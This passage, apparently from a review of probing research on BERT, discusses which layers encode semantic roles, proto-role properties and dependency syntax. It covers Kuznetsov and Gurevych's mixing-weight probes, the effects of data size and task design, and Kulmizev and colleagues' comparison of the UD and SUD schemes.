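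For rolesets, the weights were mostly on layers 6 to 10, with very little on the lowest or highest layers. In multilingual BERT, the roleset probe gave almost no weight to the first five layers in both English and Chinese. This supports Kuznetsov and Gurevych's result for English PropBank, where the predicate's weights resembled those for syntax, and suggests that the result isn't limited to the multilingual model. But Conia and Navigli didn't compare PropBank with other schemes, so they didn't retest the shift itself.

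Their results also don't support a smaller pipeline that works out the sense first and the roles afterwards. In such a pipeline, the weights for senses should fall in lower layers than those for rolesets. But nearly even weights show no preferred depth, so the results don't establish the opposite order either.

Even within PropBank, the pattern depends on the kind of predicate. Nouns such as "writer" can also have arguments, and for nouns the weights for senses and rolesets followed the same trend across the layers. A roleset probe trained on BERT's vectors for verbs transferred poorly to nouns. It scored 63.3 on them, below the 68.5 of a probe trained on nouns with a randomly initialised model. Kuznetsov and Gurevych used data with only verbs, which may therefore provide little evidence about the roles that nouns assign.

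### Proto-roles one property at a time

The 2019 probe for proto-roles had nearly uniform mixing weights. It predicted all the properties together, so the weights could have averaged out differences between them. Kuznetsov and Gurevych used 9,700 English arguments to train a separate probe for each of the eleven properties, again with separate weights for the predicate and the argument.

The score is R², the share of variation in the ratings that the probe predicts. The properties fall into two groups, those typical of the participant that acts and those typical of the one affected.

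| Typical of the acting participant | R² | Typical of the affected participant | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient | 0.83 | Stationary | 0.39 |
| Aware | 0.78 | Changes state | 0.37 |
| Acts by choice | 0.75 | Changes possession | 0.26 |
| Causes the event | 0.68 | Created | 0.22 |
| Exists as a physical object | 0.63 | Destroyed | 0.11 |
| Changes location | 0.49 | | |

The predicate's weights were not clearly higher for any layer, much as in 2019. For some properties, the argument's weights were higher for certain layers, in a pattern similar to the ones for dependencies and ordinary roles. All of these properties except "stationary" are typical of the acting participant. Kuznetsov and Gurevych noticed that all of them, including "stationary", also tend to go with grammatical subjects, though they add that the match isn't strict.

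Some proto-role properties therefore have a preferred depth in BERT, which a single set of weights can hide, so it is misleading to say that BERT has no preferred layers for proto-roles. The connection with subjects also suggests that a probe might predict awareness partly from whether the word is a subject. It would then favour the layers where grammatical relations are easy to find, even though awareness is a semantic property.

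The flat weights of the other properties are harder to interpret. A probe that predicts only 11% of the variation in "destroyed" gets little useful information from any layer, so training does little to favor one layer over another. But low R² can't be the whole explanation, because "stationary" and "changes state" have nearly the same R² and only "stationary" is reported to follow the pattern of the subject-like properties.

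### Training data, text and task design

Kuznetsov also tested whether the amount of training data affects the mixing weights, by training the English probes for parts of speech, dependencies and roles on samples of 100 to 5,000 sentences. With less data, the weights were more even. This partly supports the suggestion that small training sets flattened the 2019 weights for proto-roles and relations. But a rough pattern appeared with only 500 to 1,000 sentences, which contain about 1,000 to 2,000 role arguments in the English data. The 2019 study had about 7,000 examples each for proto-roles and relations, so a lack of data is a convincing explanation only if those tasks need many more examples than ordinary roles do.

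With more data, the full English collection of about 167,000 training arguments, the PropBank classifier relied on roughly the same layers as before. Kuznetsov also replaced the labels Arg0 to Arg3 with the numbers 0 to 3 and had the probe predict the number. The probe relied on a similar group of layers, although the exact weights differed. Predicting a number instead of a class made less difference than changing the annotation scheme had made for the predicate.

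To test the effect of the text, he trained probes on four English collections, all annotated in the same scheme, Universal Dependencies. They ranged from web reviews and emails to fiction and legal texts, and each had between 1,800 and 12,000 training sentences. The layers for word forms, parts of speech and dependencies followed the same order in each collection, and the weights were more even in the smaller ones. The result agrees with the comparison of Dutch news and Wikipedia texts by de Vries and colleagues, but it doesn't cover semantic roles, which may vary more between kinds of text because different verbs are common in each.

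The design of the task made a bigger difference for whole sentences. One of Kuznetsov and Gurevych's tasks was to predict whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. This task had the highest English centre of gravity, 6.28, which they took as a sign that BERT encodes higher-level meaning after syntax and roles. Kuznetsov then trained a probe on the same data to predict which of two sentences is longer. This requires no understanding of the sentences, but the probe also relied on later layers, 8 to 10. A probe that predicted the length of a single sentence relied on the middle layers.

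Sentence inference therefore comes late at least partly because it requires comparing two sentences. This leaves less evidence in the study for a final semantic stage. The late position of the English arguments doesn't depend on sentence inference, but they come only about half a layer after dependencies.

### Two kinds of dependency tree

If changing the labels can shift the layers where the predicate in semantic roles is found, it might also shift those for syntax. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compared two dependency schemes across 13 languages. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives function words a more central place.

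UD and SUD analyze parts of "the dog has chased the cat from the room" differently. In UD, "chased" is the root, "room" depends on "chased", and "from" depends on "room". In SUD, "has" is the root, "from" depends on "chased", and "room" depends on "from". Most of the other links are the same in both trees.

Kulmizev and colleagues trained a separate structural probe on each layer of multilingual BERT. Like the probe in *Derivational Probing*, it estimates how many links separate two words. A second part estimates each word's distance from the root, which is used to determine which of two linked words is the parent. The score is the share of words assigned the correct parent.

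Kulmizev and colleagues found that layers 7 and 8 generally gave the best results, and that this held across languages. On average, UD trees scored higher from layer 3 upwards, and their lead was largest at layer 7, at 3 points. The gap between the schemes hardly changed when every collection was cut to 3,664 sentences, the size of the smallest. The choice of scheme thus affected how well the probe reconstructed the trees more than it affected which layers worked best.

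SUD trees did better than UD trees in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, mainly in the first four and last two layers. In layers 7 and 8, this advantage was smaller for Basque and Turkish and almost vanished for Finnish. In Italian and Japanese, UD led by more than 10 points in the same two layers. Comparing the schemes at a single layer could therefore give a different answer from comparing them at the best layer.

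It makes sense that syntax shifts less between schemes than the predicate in semantic roles does. The two dependency schemes describe much the same structure, and neither requires the probe to sort verbs by meaning. PropBank and FrameNet differ much more from each other. The comparison also sets best layers against mixing weights, so a small shift in the weights for syntax could have gone unnoticed. But Kuznetsov also reports that his dependency probes used similar layers under different schemes.

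Kulmizev and colleagues say their results put syntax higher in the model than the 2019 study did, and they report that study's position for syntax as layers 5 to 6. This matches the study's expected layer for dependencies in BERT-large, 5.69 out of 24. But the centre of gravity for the same task was 13.75, about 57% of the way up the model. In a 12-layer model, layers 7 and 8 are 58% and 67% of the way up. The disagreement therefore comes mostly from the two ways of measuring depth, and it doesn't show that the annotation scheme or the use of a multilingual model moved syntax to higher layers.
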